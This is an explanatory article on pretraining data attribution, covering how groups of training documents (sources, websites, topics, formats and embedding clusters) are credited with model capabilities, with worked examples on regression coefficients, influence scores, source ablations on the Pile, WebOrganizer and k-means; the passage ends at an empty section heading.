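# Source labels and embedding clusters as units of pretraining data attribution

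## What does it mean to credit a group of documents with a capability?

Pretraining data attribution is the study of which parts of a language model's training text account for what the model can do. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text called the corpus. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages. Developers clean the pages and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, add code repositories, digitized books and academic papers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on about 10.6 trillion tokens, which the developers sort into web and general knowledge, source code, and mathematics.

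Few developers publish in detail what their corpora contain. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models, and the figures below come from *Olmo 3* (2025). Each row is a source, meaning a named collection within the corpus.

| Source | Kind of text | Share of the collected pool (9.31 trillion tokens) | Share of the training tokens (5.93 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
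| olmOCR science PDFs | Academic documents | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Stack-Edu | Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| FineMath 3+ | Web pages with mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv | Papers with LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic text | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The developers gave code more than four times as large a share of the training data as it had of the collected text, and mathematics pages about seven times as large a share. A choice like this presupposes some answer to the attribution question, since it assumes that another billion tokens of code will improve the model more than another billion tokens of ordinary web pages.

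A *group* is any set of training documents that receives credit as one unit; papers on data mixing call it a "domain". A *partition* divides the corpus into groups so that each document falls in exactly one. The six sources in the table form a partition, and the Olmo developers also divided the web text more finely, into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, which makes 480 groups. Other researchers divide documents by website, by format (tutorial, forum thread, academic paper), or by clusters of embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes from documents so that similar documents get nearby vectors. A *mixture* is the list of shares of training tokens that come from each group. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, as in the last column of the table.

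### The counterfactual question

Crediting a group of documents with a capability means claiming that the model would have been worse at some task if the corpus had held less of that text, or better if it had held more. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution for a single training example in the usual way, as an estimate of how the model's output would change if a developer removed or reweighted that example. *Group attribution* extends this to larger units by estimating how a group's share of training affects a chosen outcome.

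"More or less of this text" can mean several different changes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. A developer can remove the text and retrain, change its weight in training by a very small amount (the effect is then a derivative), or replace the whole mixture with another, so that one group grows while others shrink. Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one of these actions does not justify another.

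In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) show that different ways of crediting a group of documents can give very different answers. They trained small models, of 86 and 152 million parameters, on web text mixed with four families of synthetic arithmetic text, and scored 512-token blocks by the effect of slightly changing each block's training weight. The scores of the "worked examples" family averaged close to zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks cancelled out. Yet when they deleted that family from a stretch of the larger model's training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. Part of that drop may reflect unfamiliarity with the format more than a loss of arithmetic ability, since the test problems had the same format as the worked examples.

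The outcome also needs a definition. Small models perform at chance level on many tests of mathematics, code and multiple-choice knowledge, so their test scores leave nothing to attribute. Researchers therefore often use *bits-per-byte*, which is the negative log-likelihood, in bits, that the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For example, if a model gives the four-byte answer "iron" a probability of 1/256, that is 8 bits over 4 bytes, or 2 bits-per-byte. Lower is better, and the measure can show progress well before a model starts to answer correctly. Matlin and colleagues point out that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and does not define it, so a group "credited with science" has in practice lowered the loss on one set of science questions.

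### Why researchers ask about groups

In principle, one could ask the counterfactual question about every document. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and worked out from the results how much each image mattered to each prediction. Each model takes about 17 seconds to train, while a language model of useful size takes days or weeks, and Olmo 3's data pool holds almost ten billion documents.

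Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that leaving out each of n documents in turn requires at least n + 1 training runs, whereas leaving out each of k groups requires k + 1. They add that, even with unlimited computing power, the question of how a single document affects the model may have no meaningful answer at this scale. Removing one document among billions is unlikely to change the model detectably.

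Random variation in training makes detection harder still. Two runs on identical data yield different models because the initial parameters and batch order differ. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) shows that even the true effect of a single example, measured by retraining, varies from run to run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define the effect of data as a change in the distribution of outcomes over many runs.

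Attribution is more stable for groups than for individual blocks, at least in the one direct comparison Lee and colleagues provide. Their ranking of individual blocks was a good predictor of retraining results within a short window of a single run. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks was nearly unrelated to the old one (rank correlations of at most 0.09). The pattern by family persisted through all of these changes. The four families were synthetic and differed sharply in format, which favours groups, so a partition of ordinary web text may give less clear-cut results.

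The argument for groups assumes, as Ley and colleagues state, that similar data points affect models in similar ways. This assumption doesn't specify what "similar" should mean. Two documents from the same website can differ in topic, and two on the same topic can differ in format.

### Two routes to an answer

One method is to train models on different mixtures and compare them. Doing this at full size would take too much compute, so researchers use *proxy models*, small models that are each trained on one mixture and used to predict how a larger target model would do on it. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the common procedure in *Olmix* and used it in developing Olmo 3. First, the researchers draw a set of mixtures at random and train one proxy model on each; they call the collection a swarm. Next, they measure every proxy model on the outcome and fit a regression that predicts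 the outcome from each group's share of the mixture. Finally, they search for the mixture with the best predicted outcome. The regression is the important step for attribution because it describes how the outcome responds to each group's share.

In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) report that training a proxy model with 30 million parameters takes 0.2 GPU-hours, while training a target model with one billion takes 233. Training a swarm of 512 proxies therefore takes less than half as many GPU-hours as training one target model.

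Using small proxy models to estimate the effects of data works only if they respond to data as large models do. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of proxy and target models on the same mixtures and compared how they ranked the mixtures. Rankings from proxies of 15 million parameters or more had correlations above 0.89 with those from one-billion-parameter targets, while proxies of one million parameters reached only 0.73. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, 2025) also finds that training data influences models consistently across scale. Proxies are still approximations, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting bias as a drawback of the method.

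The other route needs no swarm. It starts from a trained model and computes an *influence score* for each document, an estimate from gradients of how that document changed the model's output or loss. In the classical version the estimated effect of removing document i from a corpus of n documents is

(1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

The last factor, ∇ℓ_i, is the gradient of the document's own loss, which gives the direction in which the document pulls the model's parameters. The inverse of H, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, converts this gradient into an estimated shift in the parameters. The first gradient, ∇f, converts that shift into a change in the outcome f.

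Researchers score a group by adding up the scores of its members. Koh and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show that this total exactly equals the influence function estimate for the whole group when the quantity measured is a test prediction or a test loss. A looser variant is to sort the documents by score and see which groups are concentrated at the top and bottom. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this with 26 subject classes, using the highest- and lowest-scoring 5% of documents.

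These methods measure different effects. A swarm measures the effect of actually changing the mixture, though in small models. Influence scores apply to the model of interest itself, but they extrapolate from an infinitesimal change in the documents' weight. A group's total score also grows with its size, so comparing it with the regression requires dividing it by the number of documents.

### What the coefficient of a group measures

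The simplest regression for the first route is linear:

y = Σ β_g · p_g, summed over all groups g

Here y is the outcome of a run, p_g is group g's share of the run's mixture, and β_g is the coefficient the regression estimates for that group. It is convenient to score y so that higher is better, which means reversing the sign of bits-per-byte.

The shares sum to one, so one group can grow only if another shrinks. Moving one percentage point of the training budget from group h to group g changes the predicted outcome by 0.01 · (β_g − β_h). Adding the same constant to every coefficient would shift all predictions equally without changing these differences. Attribution therefore depends on the differences between coefficients, and β_g alone does not measure the loss from deleting the group. Baniecki and colleagues centre their coefficients on zero for this reason, so a positive value means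 that a group is worth more than average.

The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues connect β_g to the documents inside the group. A *datamodel* predicts the outcome of training from a list of which examples were in the training set. In its linear form, each example i has a number θ_i, and the predicted outcome is the sum of these numbers over the examples present. Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024) note in *DsDm* that this gives each example a fixed effect, whatever else the training set contains. Despite this simplification, predictions for new random subsets correlated with the image classifiers' actual average outputs at above 0.99.

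Baniecki and colleagues derive the group coefficient from the document effects. Suppose a run trains on N documents of equal length (their units are sequences of 2,048 tokens), and group g contains n_g documents.

1. The mixture assigns N · p_g places to group g, and the developers fill them by drawing from the group at random, without repeats.
2. Each document in g therefore has a probability of N · p_g / n_g of entering the run.
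3. If document effects add up, the expected outcome is the sum, over all documents, of θ_i times this probability.
4. Within group g the factor N · p_g is the same for every document. Taking it outside the sum leaves N · p_g times the average of θ_i in the group.

Comparing this with the linear equation gives β_g = N × (average θ_i in group g). The coefficient is the average effect of the group's documents, scaled up to the size of a full run. It equals the expected outcome of a run on that group alone, if the group is large enough to fill the run. If every document forms its own group, the equation reduces to a datamodel.

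Baniecki and colleagues call the partition arbitrary, since the derivation requires only random sampling within each group. A partition by the first letter of each document would satisfy it as well as one by topic. Differences in effect between documents in the same group enter the equation only as noise, because two runs with the same mixture draw different documents.

### When effects do not add up

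The derivation assumes additivity, but real documents interact. Suppose two near-identical documents teach the same fact, and knowing it raises the outcome by 3 points. Either document alone gives 3 points, and both together still give 3. Adding each document separately to a corpus that has neither gives effects that sum to 6, while removing each separately from a corpus that has both gives effects that sum to 0. Complementary documents produce the opposite errors. If the 3 points come only when both documents are present, the separate additions sum to 0 and the separate removals sum to 6.

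In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain that influence scores are additive because they rely on a first-order approximation. The effects measured by retraining are not additive in general. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write the exact effect of deleting a group as the sum of the individual effects plus a correction for every subset of two or more members. They also construct a case in which the group's effect is exponentially larger than that sum.

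Interactions between documents in a mixture make the effect of a group's share nonlinear. Redundant documents bring diminishing returns, so the tenth percentage point of a group adds less than the first. There may also be a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in what a model learns as the mixing ratio varies, where a linear model would predict a steady rise. Repetition also causes nonlinearity and is common in practice. The derivation above allows no repetition, but Olmo 3 took 409 billion training tokens from a pool of 137 billion tokens of code, about three passes over the same text.

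A linear regression still returns a coefficient in such cases, but that coefficient summarizes the group's effect over the mixtures the researchers happened to sample. Sampling mixtures from another region could give a different coefficient.

### A corpus with two sources

Even when effects are perfectly additive, what the coefficients can show depends on how the corpus is partitioned. For example, a corpus might contain only science and cooking documents, half from source A and half from source B. Source A is 80% science and source B is 20% science. The outcome is performance on science questions. On the scale of a full run, a science document has an effect of 4 and a cooking document has an effect of 0, so training on science alone would score 4.

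By topic the coefficients are 4 and 0. By source they are averages over what each source contains:

- β_A = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2
- β_B = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8

We can use variance to measure how much the source partition loses. Half of all documents are science, so the average effect is 2, every document's effect is 2 away from that average, and the variance of document effects is 4. The two source averages are each 1.2 away from 2, so the variance between sources is 1.44. The source partition therefore captures 1.44 of the 4, or 36%, while the topic partition captures all of it. The remaining 2.56 is variance within sources, which the source coefficients cannot represent.

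The source coefficients correctly predict that moving ten percentage points of the budget from B to A raises the outcome by 0.24. But A's coefficient of 3.2 depends on how much of its text is science, so it is not a fixed property of the source. If only half the text in a later crawl of A is science, the coefficient falls to 2 although the label has not changed. The partition also limits what a developer can achieve by reweighting, since the best mixture of sources scores 3.2 and the best mixture of topics scores 4.

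A good fit would not reveal the problem. A proxy run on one billion tokens contains about 488,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each sequence counts as one document, random sampling of documents within the sources adds a variance of at most 2.56 / 488,000, a standard deviation of roughly 0.002. The outcome ranges from 0.8 to 3.2. Leaving aside the randomness of training, the regression on sources would therefore predict new mixtures almost perfectly and still leave 64% of the variance in document effects unexplained.

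The topic partition did well only because topic was the cause. Suppose instead that format determines the effect. A tutorial has an effect of 4 and a forum thread an effect of 0, whatever their topic, and each topic is half tutorials and half threads. Science and cooking then both average 2, so the topic partition captures none of the variance, and a researcher who looked only at topics would conclude that the choice of text makes no difference. How much variance the source partition captures depends on how tutorials and threads are distributed across the sources.

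| What decides a document's effect | Make-up of the sources | Coefficients by source (A, B) | By topic (science, cooking) | By format (tutorial, thread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A 80% science, B 20%; formats even throughout | 3.2, 0.8 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Format | A 80% science, B 20%; formats even throughout | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Format | A 80% tutorials, B 20%; topics even throughout | 3.2, 0.8 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |

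The first and last rows have the same source coefficients but different causes. Someone who knew only that A scores 3.2 and B scores 0.8 could not tell whether to look for more science or more tutorials. A partition can show only the differences between its own groups, and a source may receive credit for anything it contains. Similarly, if most of the science documents had been tutorials, science would have received credit for the effect of the tutorial format.

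## What can source and website labels show?

The simplest groups come from records of where developers collected each document. These provenance labels exist at three levels. The broadest is the name of the dataset, such as C4, a cleaned copy of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, or the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 2020. Developers download a dataset as a unit, so every document in it has that label. Documents within a dataset may also have a source label. C4 has only one source, but the Pile labels its documents by 22 sources, including Wikipedia, code repositories and medical papers, so developers can leave one out when they train on it.

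The most specific label is the URL domain, the host name in the web address from which a crawler fetched the page. Crawlers store the address with the text, so a short program can extract the host name. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) used host names to match documents to Common Crawl's map of links between websites. Only about 5% of the documents had hosts that were missing from the map, and these were discarded. But host names don't correspond exactly to publishers. For example, the mobile edition of Spanish Wikipedia has its own host name.

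### Why developers use these labels

Source and website labels require almost no extra work because they come with the text. They also do not depend on a classifier or embedding model, so they stay the same when a researcher switches to a newer one. Two teams that remove Wikipedia from the Pile remove the same documents, which makes their results easier to compare. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of data mixing, researchers often define groups by source.

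The labels also match the decisions that developers face. While building the Olmo models, Chen and colleagues repeatedly added, removed and revised whole datasets. Developers can also sign licences with publishers, but not with clusters of similar documents. Website owners set rules for each host in a file called robots.txt, which specifies the pages that crawlers may fetch. *Apertus* (2025) explains that the developers of the Swiss model of the same name excluded websites that block popular AI crawlers, and applied the blocks retroactively to pages from older crawls.

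A website label can also connect text to facts that the text doesn't reveal, such as who controls the publisher. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) linked crawled pages to a list of state media outlets. Among state media pages in English crawls, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and state media supplied 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. These figures measure how much of this text is present, and finding its effect on a model requires training with and without it.

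### Removing sources from the Pile

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran what was then the largest published experiment of this kind. They merged the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups that a developer could choose to license or scrape more of. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole Pile and nine more, each with a different group removed. They finetuned every model on the same set of questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. They also used an automatic classifier to measure how often the models produced toxic text.

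The table gives the change in each score relative to the model trained on the whole Pile. OpenWeb consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to.

| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Question answering | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 14.9% | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 | +0.8 |
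| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Social media | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Removing Common Crawl hurt question answering most, but it was also the largest group. Per percentage point of text removed, the drop was about 0.4 for books and 0.2 for Common Crawl. The three groups whose removal hurt question answering most were also those whose removal most reduced toxic generation. Removing them also made the models slightly worse at recognising toxic text, by 1.3 to 1.9.

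Some effects were specific to a subject. Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8, more than removing any other source did. But scores on academic questions rose by 2.2 without the academic papers and fell by 5.9 without Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that plenty of academic information remains when the papers are gone. If so, the papers may be useful but redundant in this corpus.

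Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per condition. All nine removals lowered scores on web questions by at least 2.5. Even removing social media, about 1% of the text, lowered them by 3.7. The single model trained on the whole Pile may have happened to do well on those questions, which would make every removal look harmful. The results for large groups are also confounded by size. Removing Common Crawl shrinks the Pile by more than a quarter, so part of the loss may come from having less varied text of any kind.

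### Later ablations

Researchers still remove sources one at a time, and some later designs address that confound. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) adapts a 1.35-billion-parameter French model to Québec French. Each time the researchers removed a genre, they repeated the remaining text to restore the total of 30 million tokens. Removing informal text raised accuracy on a sentiment test from 53.1% to 65.0%, and the researchers concluded that such text interferes with an ability the model already had. Because the total was fixed, part of the gain may also come from the larger shares of the other genres.

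A source can seem helpful or harmful depending on which outcome is measured. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports a small experiment of 400 training steps on Pashto text, in which news radio made up 35.6% of the documents. Without the radio text, the model predicted missing words slightly better, but its score for recognising names fell to 13%. The researchers attribute the better predictions to more varied text in each training step, because broadcast speech is repetitive.

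Some components have effects too large to be due to chance. In *MixtureVitae* (2025), models trained at a scale of 100 billion tokens solved 47% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with the full dataset. They solved 41% without the web pages and only 3% without the instruction data. But the "instruction" component also included the reasoning and mathematics data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

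In the most informative recent study, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered training data by website to measure what developers lose by respecting robots.txt. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl, and removed every website that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They also trained a model without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4%. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

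Average accuracy on ten general benchmarks hardly changed. It was 42.5% with all websites, 42.8% without those that had opted out, and 42.6% when news publishers were also removed. Individual benchmarks varied more. One rose by 5.3 points after the opted-out sites were removed, which is probably noise between single runs. More surprisingly, removing the news sites did not lower scores on questions about political claims or facts that change over time.

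Fan and colleagues found a likely reason by searching for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appeared on the New York Times website. Such matches appeared in 0.354% of documents before the removal and 0.267% afterwards. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A URL domain records where a crawler found a text, which is not always where the text originated, so removing a publisher's website removes only some of the copies. Removing the website still reduced some knowledge, as accuracy on factual questions written from New York Times articles fell from 28.9% to 27.5%.

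Medical websites gave the clearest positive result. Fan and colleagues started with a model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out websites, then trained it on 100 billion more with or without selected sites restored. Restoring medical sites raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%. Restoring news or science sites left it between 61.2% and 61.6%. The same comparison on a model with far less training showed no gain on PubMedQA, so the value of these sites may depend on what the model has already learned.

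### Ranking websites with existing models

Training a new model for each website would take far too much compute. Researchers can total influence scores by source instead, but *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) ranks websites without computing gradients or training any model. Its premise is that text from a website may be good training data for a benchmark if models with a low loss on that website also tend to do well on the benchmark.

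They took 90 public language models and 9,841 URL domains, each with at least 25 pages in a sample of web text. For every model and website they computed the average loss in bits-per-byte on 25 pages. The score of website j is then

γ_j = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) · (rank_j(x_k) − rank_j(x_l)), summed over pairs of models k and l

Here y is a model's error on the benchmark, and x is its loss on the website. The models are ranked by loss, with rank 1 for the lowest. Suppose that model A makes the fewest errors on the benchmark, B is next and C makes the most. On one website their losses have ranks 1, 2 and 3. Counting each pair once, the score is (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 4. On another website the ranks are 2, 1 and 3, so the score is (1 − 2) + (3 − 2) + (3 − 1) = 2. The first website scores higher because its losses order the models exactly as the benchmark does. Using ranks keeps a few extreme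 losses from dominating the score.

To build a training set, Thrush and colleagues took all the text from the highest-scoring website, then the next, until they reached their token budget. They usually also trained a simple text classifier to tell selected websites from the rest and used it to choose individual pages.

Thrush and colleagues tested the method by training models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens. Across eight benchmarks, four of them in languages other than English, its average rank among seven selection methods was 1.75, against 3.75 for random selection. A handcrafted quality filter did slightly better, at 1.375, but only when the researchers also specified which language each benchmark needed. They then preregistered a further experiment and trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method gave clear gains on raw web text, and the gains grew with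 model size, but it gave none on text that other researchers had already filtered heavily.

The website scores are correlations, so they do not establish that training on a website improves a benchmark score. Thrush and colleagues did not know what the 90 models had trained on, so they could not relate the amount of text from a website to benchmark scores. A larger or longer-trained model tends to have lower losses on most websites and higher benchmark scores, and this alone can produce a positive website score. A model's average loss over all the websites predicted its benchmark results nearly as well as the weighted scores did. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the average accounted for 86% of the variance among held-out models and the weighted scores for 89%.

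The top websites for ARC Easy included those of optometrists, children's hospitals and an animal hospital. Optometrists' web pages seem unlikely to be an especially good source of school science. They may rank highly because generally capable models predict their kind of text well. The training experiments provide causal evidence only for the selected text as a whole, so they can't confirm the rank of any one website.

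### Too few labels, or too many

Source ablations worked on the Pile because Common Crawl was only about a quarter of it. In Olmo 3, the same label covers 76% of the training tokens. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out that FineWeb and DCLM, two widely used corpora of trillions of tokens, come entirely from Common Crawl. Partly because a corpus with only one source leaves nothing to compare, researchers have turned to the content of the pages. *Topic Over Source* (2025) reports better benchmark results from mixing by topic than from mixing by source.

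Dividing Common Crawl by website produces millions of groups, most of them small. In a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 URL domains with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. They rejected grouping by URL domain because so many small groups don't give people a useful overview of a corpus, and because it is hard to learn how to balance that many groups.

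*Olmix* recommends a swarm of at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs for m groups, based on tests with up to 24 groups. If that rule held for the 18,500 larger websites, it would require about 55,500 runs. At the 0.2 GPU-hours per run that Baniecki and colleagues report, these would use as much compute as training nearly 48 of their one-billion-parameter target models. Each run would also include very little text from most websites. A run on one billion tokens in the corpus's natural proportions would include one document in 200, or about five from a website with 1,000 documents.

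Merging websites makes the number manageable, but someone must decide which ones belong together. Fan and colleagues used an existing list of news publishers, which worked because their question was about news publishers. A more general approach is to use links. *Hubs or Fringes* scores each website by how central it is in the network of links and gives all its pages that score. Ostendorff (2026) reports in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that the DCLM developers sorted documents into five bins by PageRank, a measure of this kind, and that no bin trained a better model than a random sample. How well linked a website is evidently does little to predict how useful its text is for training.

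### Useful and useless text under one label

Pages from the same website can differ greatly. Ostendorff measured this variation in three million pages from about 533,000 websites, with ten classifiers of the kind developers use to select training text. Six estimate a page's general quality and four score its topic. For each classifier, Ostendorff calculated the share of the variance in scores that lies between websites, which was 36% in the earlier example of science and cooking. Across the ten classifiers, this share ranged from 43% to 62%, so the remaining 38% to 57% was variation among pages of the same website.

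A website label is therefore informative but incomplete, at least about these scores. The average quality of three pages from a website had a rank correlation of 0.53 with that of its other pages, which is enough to help a crawler decide where to fetch more. But the classifiers only predict how useful a page will be, so the variance in actual training effects could be split differently between and within websites. Thrush and colleagues' training runs also suggest that the label is incomplete, because their models did better when trained on pages the classifier chose individually than on whole websites. They suggest the finer selection as a possible reason.

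Removing a large source can have both good and bad effects. Longpre and colleagues found that the books in the Pile scored high on predicted quality but also contained far more profane and sexual text than the average source. Removing them made the model less toxic but worse at answering questions. A developer can't keep the benefit without the toxicity just by changing the share of books, and the ablation doesn't show which books to keep.

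## How are topic, format and cluster groups made?

A source label can put a medical article and an advertisement in the same group because one crawler fetched both. To separate such documents, researchers group them by their text. They either write a list of classes and train a classifier to apply it, or use an algorithm to cluster similar documents and then work out what each cluster contains. In both methods, people and language models make choices that affect which group is later credited with a capability.

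### Classes written in advance: WebOrganizer

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A recipe, for example, has the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. Knowing a page's topic reveals little about its format. The normalized mutual information between the two partitions, a score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), is only about 0.10.

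The researchers wanted a small number of classes, each making up a reasonable share of the web. They drafted broad classes from themes common to existing schemes, such as the volunteer-edited directory Curlie, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's ontology. They then asked Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, to classify sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading its answers.

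Some revisions merged rare classes into larger ones. Mathematics became part of Science & Technology, so an experiment with these topics cannot credit mathematics separately from biology. Other revisions suited the labelling model, which sees only a page's text and web address. It was unsure how to tell comment sections from discussion forums, so the researchers combined them. They also wrote rules for ambiguous pages:

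| Page | Label under the rules |
|---|---|
| Detailed description of a tourist destination | Topic: History (which includes geography) |
| Page about health insurance | Topic: Finance & Business |
| Book excerpt about a first date | Topic: Social Life |
| Newspaper interview | Format: Audio Transcript |
| Research paper about legal issues | Format: Academic Writing |

The rules are sensible, but a class name alone can mislead. If an experiment attributes a capability to text labeled History, the documents that contributed to it might include travel guides.

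For each page, the labelling model received the class definitions in random order, each with a letter from A to X, and five worked examples of difficult cases. The probabilities it gave to the 24 letters formed a graded label, such as 80% Health and 15% Science & Technology. Labelling billions of pages this way would cost far too much, so Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to predict the labels, a procedure called distillation. They trained it first on one million pages labelled by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter model. They did this separately for topics and formats.

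The classifiers were tested on 10,000 other pages, but the test counted only those for which the large model gave one class a probability of at least 75%.

| | Topics | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that met the 75% threshold | 86% | 79% |
| Classifier agrees with the large model on these pages | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Agreement for the worst class | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| Agreement if the classifier does not see the web address | 92.1% | 88.9% |
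| Large model agrees with itself on these pages | 98% | 97% |

The last row comes from running the large model again with the definitions and examples in a different order. This changes 2–3% of its labels, so Wettig and colleagues estimate that the classifiers add about 4–5 percentage points of error.

Agreement with Llama over all pages is probably lower, because the test left out the difficult ones. If the classifiers disagreed with Llama on every page below the threshold, overall agreement would be 80% for topics and 73% for formats. The true figures should lie between these and the ones in the table. The test does not show how often Llama itself is wrong.

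The web address matters more for formats than for topics. Removing it lowers agreement on formats by almost three points. The labels therefore depend partly on where a page came from, even though the classes describe its content.

### How k-means works

A designed taxonomy can find only the classes that its authors thought of. Clustering starts without classes. An embedding model first turns each document into a vector, and *k-means*, the usual algorithm, then divides the vectors into k clusters:

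1. Choose k starting points, called centres.
2. Assign each document to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the documents assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

For example, suppose that each vector is a single number and six documents lie at 0, 2, 4, 10, 12 and 14. We want two clusters and start with centres at 0 and 2. Only the first document is nearest to the centre at 0. The other five go to the second centre, which moves to their average, 8.4. The documents at 2 and 4 are now closer to the first centre and switch to it. The centres move to 2 and 12, and no document switches again. The final clusters are {0, 2, 4} and {10, 12, 14}.

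Each step reduces the sum of squared distances between documents and their centres, or leaves it unchanged. The final result may still not be the best possible, and different starting points can lead to different clusters. The researcher must also choose k in advance. K-means assigns every document to a cluster, so a page that resembles nothing else still joins the nearest one.

The *silhouette score* helps to judge the result. For one document, let a be its average distance to the other documents in its cluster, and b its average distance to the documents in the nearest other cluster. The score is

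s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the document is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on a boundary between clusters, and a negative value suggests it belongs in another cluster. For the document at 4, a is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and b is (6 + 8 + 10) / 3 = 8, so the score is 5/8, or about 0.63.

The average over all six documents is about 0.73. If we make three clusters by separating the document at 10 from those at 12 and 14, the average falls to 0.41 (a document alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention), so two clusters are better by this measure. The score measures only how well separated the clusters are in the embedding space, so a high score does not imply that the documents in a cluster have similar effects on training.

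### Clusters named afterwards: DataWeave

The topics in *Topic Over Source* come from a pipeline called DataWeave, which combines clustering with names from a language model. It has five steps:

1. BGE, a family of embedding models, converts the documents into vectors.
2. The researchers use k-means to form 10,000 small clusters, then group these into 300, with the silhouette score as their criterion.
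3. OpenAI's model GPT-4o summarizes the contents of the clusters and proposes names.
4. Similar names are merged, which leaves 12 topics.
5. The researchers train a classifier on the resulting labels, so that they can label further documents directly.

The boundaries of the 12 topics come from clustering and merging, although the topics look like a designed taxonomy. The embedding model and k-means group the documents before the clusters are named, so if a cluster contains both nutrition research and diet advertisements, renaming it will not separate them. The merging step then combines 300 clusters into 12 topics based on what their names mean.

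GPT-4o's first choice of topic matched the pipeline's label in 57% of cases, and one of its top three choices matched in 81%. Random guessing among 12 equally common topics would give 8% and 25%. The gap between 57% and 81% suggests that many disagreements concern documents that fit two or three topics, though in 19% of cases the label was not among GPT-4o's top three. WebOrganizer's 93.5% comes from an easier test, because that test excludes uncertain pages and compares a classifier with the model it was trained to imitate.

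Wrong labels make the groups look more alike than they are. To estimate by how much, suppose that there are k topics of equal size, that a fraction q of the labels is right, and that the errors fall evenly on the other topics. A group's coefficient then averages over its own documents and some from every other topic, so the differences between coefficients shrink by a factor of

q − (1 − q) / (k − 1)

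With 24 topics and 93.5% correct labels, the factor is 0.93. The variance between groups is multiplied by the square of the factor, so the labels retain about 87% of it. With 12 topics and 57% correct labels, the factor is 0.53 and the labels retain 28%. The second calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it is only accurate if GPT-4o is always right and errors are random. Confusing two similar topics does less damage if their documents also have similar effects. But label errors tend to hide real differences, so a small gap between two topics is weak evidence that they are equally useful.

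### Clusters pruned and merged: CLIMB

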